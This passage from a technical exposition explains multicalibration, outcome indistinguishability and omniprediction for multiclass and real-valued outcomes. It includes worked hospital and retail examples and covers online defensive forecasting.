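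The same paper reduces the data needed for multicalibration by adapting a leakage simulation algorithm from cryptography. With d classes and tolerance ε, the earlier bound was (d/ε)^(4d) times the logarithm of the number of groups. The new bound is (1/ε)^d plus that logarithm. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the two powers are 10⁸⁰ and 10¹⁰, and both bounds leave out further factors that are polynomial in d/ε. Adding groups now increases the bound only slightly, but each extra class still multiplies the (1/ε)^d term by ten at this tolerance.

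With a thousand classes, a developer has to accept a weaker condition than full calibration. One option is to check only the first few moments of the forecasts within each group. The paper's bound for this check grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, while the earlier bound grew with the number itself, so a thousand classes contribute a factor of about 7 instead of 1,000. Another option is decision calibration, which checks only a few average errors for each user who chooses among a few actions.

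### When the outcome is a number

A length of stay could be any of a hundred values or more. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) first considers predictors that state a whole distribution for every patient. The algorithm starts with the same distribution for everyone. Whenever some test has an advantage above ε, it finds the outcomes for which the test outputs 1, raises or lowers their probabilities by a factor of about 1 + ε/2, and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Each correction lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance from the true distributions, by at least ε²/4, so with 100 possible outcomes, equal starting probabilities and ε = 0.1, the algorithm makes at most about 1,840 corrections.

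The data needed for a finite list of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes. Full calibration needs much more data because it includes a separate test for every forecast the predictor might state. Computing time, however, grows in proportion to the number of outcomes, since each correction may have to go through all of them.

A developer could save effort by predicting only the mean and variance and assuming a standard shape, such as a normal distribution. But if the shape is wrong, some test may always distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones, even when the mean and variance are right. For a patient whose stay has a mean of 4 days and a standard deviation of 4, the normal distribution gives a 16% chance of a negative stay. Real stays are never negative, so the test "the stay is negative" has an advantage of 0.16.

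The remaining option is to state a few statistics and leave the rest of the distribution open. The simulated label is then ambiguous, because many distributions can have the same mean. Dwork and colleagues give an example with outcomes between 0 and 1. Suppose no real outcome is above 1/2 and half of them are at most 1/4, so a stated mean of 1/2 is too high. A distribution that always gives 1/2 still matches the real outcomes on the test "at most 1/2", and a fair coin toss between 0 and 1 matches them on the test "at most 1/4". Each test alone therefore accepts the forecast, although no single distribution with a mean of 1/2 matches the real outcomes on both. To avoid the ambiguity, Dwork and colleagues define *oblivious* tests, whose chance of outputting 1 depends on the outcome's distribution only through the stated statistics. Every distribution consistent with the forecast gives such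 a test the same chance of outputting 1.

Some statistics can't be checked from data. If half the patients are certain to have outcome 0 and half are certain to have outcome 1, each patient's variance is 0 but the group's variance is 1/4, so a correct forecast of each patient's variance would look wrong. A forecast of zero variance for everyone can also always pass if the tests don't use the predicted mean. Such a forecast is consistent with a world in which each patient's outcome was certain in advance.

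The comparison works for statistics that are averages of some function of the outcome, because a group's average equals the average of its members' averages. For these, Dwork and colleagues prove that passing oblivious tests is equivalent to multicalibration of the statistics, up to a factor of 2 in the tolerance. A predictor can handle the variance by predicting the averages of y and y², which determine it.

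### Choosing an action takes less than predicting its loss

Suppose a hospital plans a stay of a days for each patient, and its loss is (y − a)², where y is the actual stay in days. For a patient whose stay has mean m and variance V, the expected loss is V + (m − a)², so the best plan is a = m. The hospital can choose this plan without knowing V, but it needs V to predict its loss, which is V on average.

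On ward A, half the patients stay 3 days and half stay 5. On ward B, half stay 1 day and half stay 7. The mean is 4 on both wards, so the best plan is 4 days for everyone, but the loss is 1 per patient on ward A and 9 on ward B. If the predictor states a mean of 4 and an average of y² of 17 for both wards, ward A has no gap and ward B has a gap of 25 − 17 = 8. In general, if the predictor states m₁(x) for the average of y and m₂(x) for that of y²,

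loss gap = E[(y² − m₂(x)) − 2a(x) · (y − m₁(x))].

Comparing two plans requires only the mean, because y² appears in both losses and cancels. On either ward, planning 6 days for everyone gives an average loss 4 higher than planning 4 days. A hospital can therefore choose between plans using a forecast of the mean, but to predict the loss itself it also needs the variance. With yes-or-no outcomes, the mean is enough for both, because y² = y and the mean determines the variance.

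### A few statistics for a whole family of losses

*Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* extends the idea to many losses at once. Its example is a retailer who orders t units of a product at a wholesale price c and sells them for $1 each. If demand is y, the loss is c · t − min(t, y). The wholesale price changes from day to day, so the forecaster knows the formula for the loss but not the value of c.

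The paper looks for functions s₁, …, s_d of the outcome such that every loss in the family is approximately a combination of them:

ℓ(y, a) ≈ r₀(a) + Σᵢ rᵢ(a) · sᵢ(y).

If the predictor gives an estimate pᵢ(x) of the average of each sᵢ(y), the retailer can compute the expected loss of every action. The gap between the average loss on real outcomes and the average computed loss is, up to the approximation error, the average of Σᵢ rᵢ(a(x)) · (sᵢ(y) − pᵢ(x)). When the outcome is one of several classes, the functions sᵢ are the indicators 1{y = j}, and for squared loss they are y and y².

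| Family of losses, for outcomes between 0 and 1 | Number of statistics that suffice for tolerance ε |
|---|---|
| Squared loss | 2 |
| (y − a)^q for all even q up to n | about √(n · log(1/ε)) |
| Convex in the outcome, with bounded slope | about ε^(−2/3), times logarithms |
| Any loss with bounded slope in the outcome | about 1/ε |

Even absolute loss |y − a| requires on the order of ε^(−2/3) statistics, because its corner moves with the action. That many also suffice for convex losses. The proof approximates each loss by a sum of hinges, functions that are flat up to some point and then rise in a straight line. Placing a hinge at each of m = 1/ε grid points would take m statistics. The construction keeps only every t-th hinge, which takes m/t statistics, and fills in the others with step functions, which about t² statistics can approximate closely enough. Setting m/t equal to t² gives t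 = m^(1/3), for a total of about m^(2/3) = ε^(−2/3) statistics.

The improvement is asymptotic. The proven bound includes the cube of log(1/ε), so if the constants are 1, it is smaller than the simple 1/ε bound only when the tolerance ε is below about 10⁻¹³.

Simulated labels are a problem here too, because a forecast may not match any distribution. For example, no distribution has an average of 4 for y and 10 for y², since the average of y² must be at least 4² = 16. The paper therefore draws each simulated label from the real outcomes of cases with the same forecast. Best responses now automatically have the same loss on real and simulated labels, but a rival's two losses are close only if the predictor is both calibrated and multiaccurate.

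Calibration and multiaccuracy keep the roles they have in the binary case if we drop simulated labels and compare the real loss with the loss that the stated statistics imply. Calibration of the statistics controls the gap between the two losses for best responses, and multiaccuracy for the weightings rᵢ(c(x)) controls it for rivals. Omniprediction still follows because the best response has the lowest implied loss. If the calibration error is β, the multiaccuracy error is α for each of the d statistics, and the absolute values of the coefficients rᵢ(a) sum to at most λ, the tolerance is λβ + dα plus twice the approximation error. The bound proved through simulated labels is up to three times as large.

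| | Yes or no | d classes | A number, with d statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor states | one probability | d probabilities | d averages |
| Weights on the errors | ℓ(1, a) − ℓ(0, a) | ℓ(j, a) for each class | rᵢ(a) for each statistic |
| Distribution for the simulated label | fixed by the forecast | fixed by the forecast | may not exist or be unique |
| Forecast values to check for full calibration | about 1/ε | about (1/ε)^(d−1) | about (1/ε)^d |

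The last row shows why the number of statistics, d, matters so much. The algorithm's running time is exponential in d only because of calibration, while the number of calls to the learner grows in proportion to d.

### Passing the tests one case at a time

The results so far assume that the training cases and the new cases come from the same fixed population. Farina and Perdomo (2026) drop this assumption. In each round t, the forecaster sees a record x_t, states a distribution for the outcome and some statistics p_t of that distribution, and then sees the outcome y_t. Records and outcomes can be arbitrary, even chosen by an opponent. The gap for each test is the difference between the test's total over the real outcomes and its expected total over outcomes drawn from the stated distributions.

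Defensive forecasting corrects past errors without trying to guess what comes next. In the simplest case, the outcome is 0 or 1 and the only test is whether the forecasts are right on average. The forecaster can say 1 whenever past forecasts have been too low in total, and 0 otherwise. The total error then never exceeds 1, whatever the outcomes are. These forecasts are useless, so the value of the guarantee depends entirely on the tests.

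The full algorithm keeps a running total of past errors, weighted by the features that the tests use. It draws each forecast from a distribution chosen so that, whatever the outcome, the new error is expected to push the total at most slightly further in its current direction. The squared length of the total then grows by at most a constant per round, so after T rounds its length is at most proportional to √T, and the average gap shrinks like 1/√T. Outcomes drawn from the stated distributions would also produce gaps of that order by chance.

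The tests have the form h(x, p) · s(y), where s(y) is the list of statistics and h belongs to a space of functions defined by a kernel, a measure of similarity between cases. Such a space can contain infinitely many tests, such as every weighted sum of the features, but the algorithm doesn't have to check them one by one.

When the outcome is one of several classes, a seller can include the loss vectors of its customers' best responses among the features. The paper's theorem then bounds each customer's average gap by 2√(r/T) for r customers, T cases and loss vectors of length at most 1. With 100 customers and a million cases, the bound is 0.02. The seller doesn't need full calibration, which can take a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε in the online setting.

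The guarantee doesn't assume that the truth has a simple form, but it does assume that certain computations are feasible:

- The kernel must be quick to evaluate.
- There must be a fast procedure that decides whether any distribution has a given list of statistics and, if none does, finds a constraint that the list violates.
- There must be a fast way to construct a distribution with those statistics.

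Farina and Perdomo give these procedures for classes, for the moments of a bounded number, and for the means and covariances of a vector inside a ball. For higher moments of vectors, the second procedure is as hard as minimising polynomials over the set of outcomes. The total running time is nearly linear in T when the tests use a moderate number of explicit features. Otherwise, each round must revisit all earlier rounds, and the total running time grows like T².

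The constants can also be large. If a predictor must match the moments of pupils' test scores in every group that a decision tree of depth r can define from n yes-or-no features, the bound on the total gap over T pupils is proportional to n^r · √T. With 20 features and depth 3, the bound on the average gap falls below 1 only after about 64 million pupils, ignoring other factors.

The generated outcomes only need to pass the chosen tests. If the tests check only means, the algorithm can put all its probability on the mean. In the paper's example of daily rainfall in the 50 US states, the tests check each state's mean and variance and the correlations between states, so the forecasts reflect that a storm in Massachusetts probably also hits Rhode Island. But the construction puts all the probability on at most 101 rainfall patterns and only requires them to lie inside a ball, so some can include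 negative rain, and anyone who looked at a simulated day could tell it from a real one.
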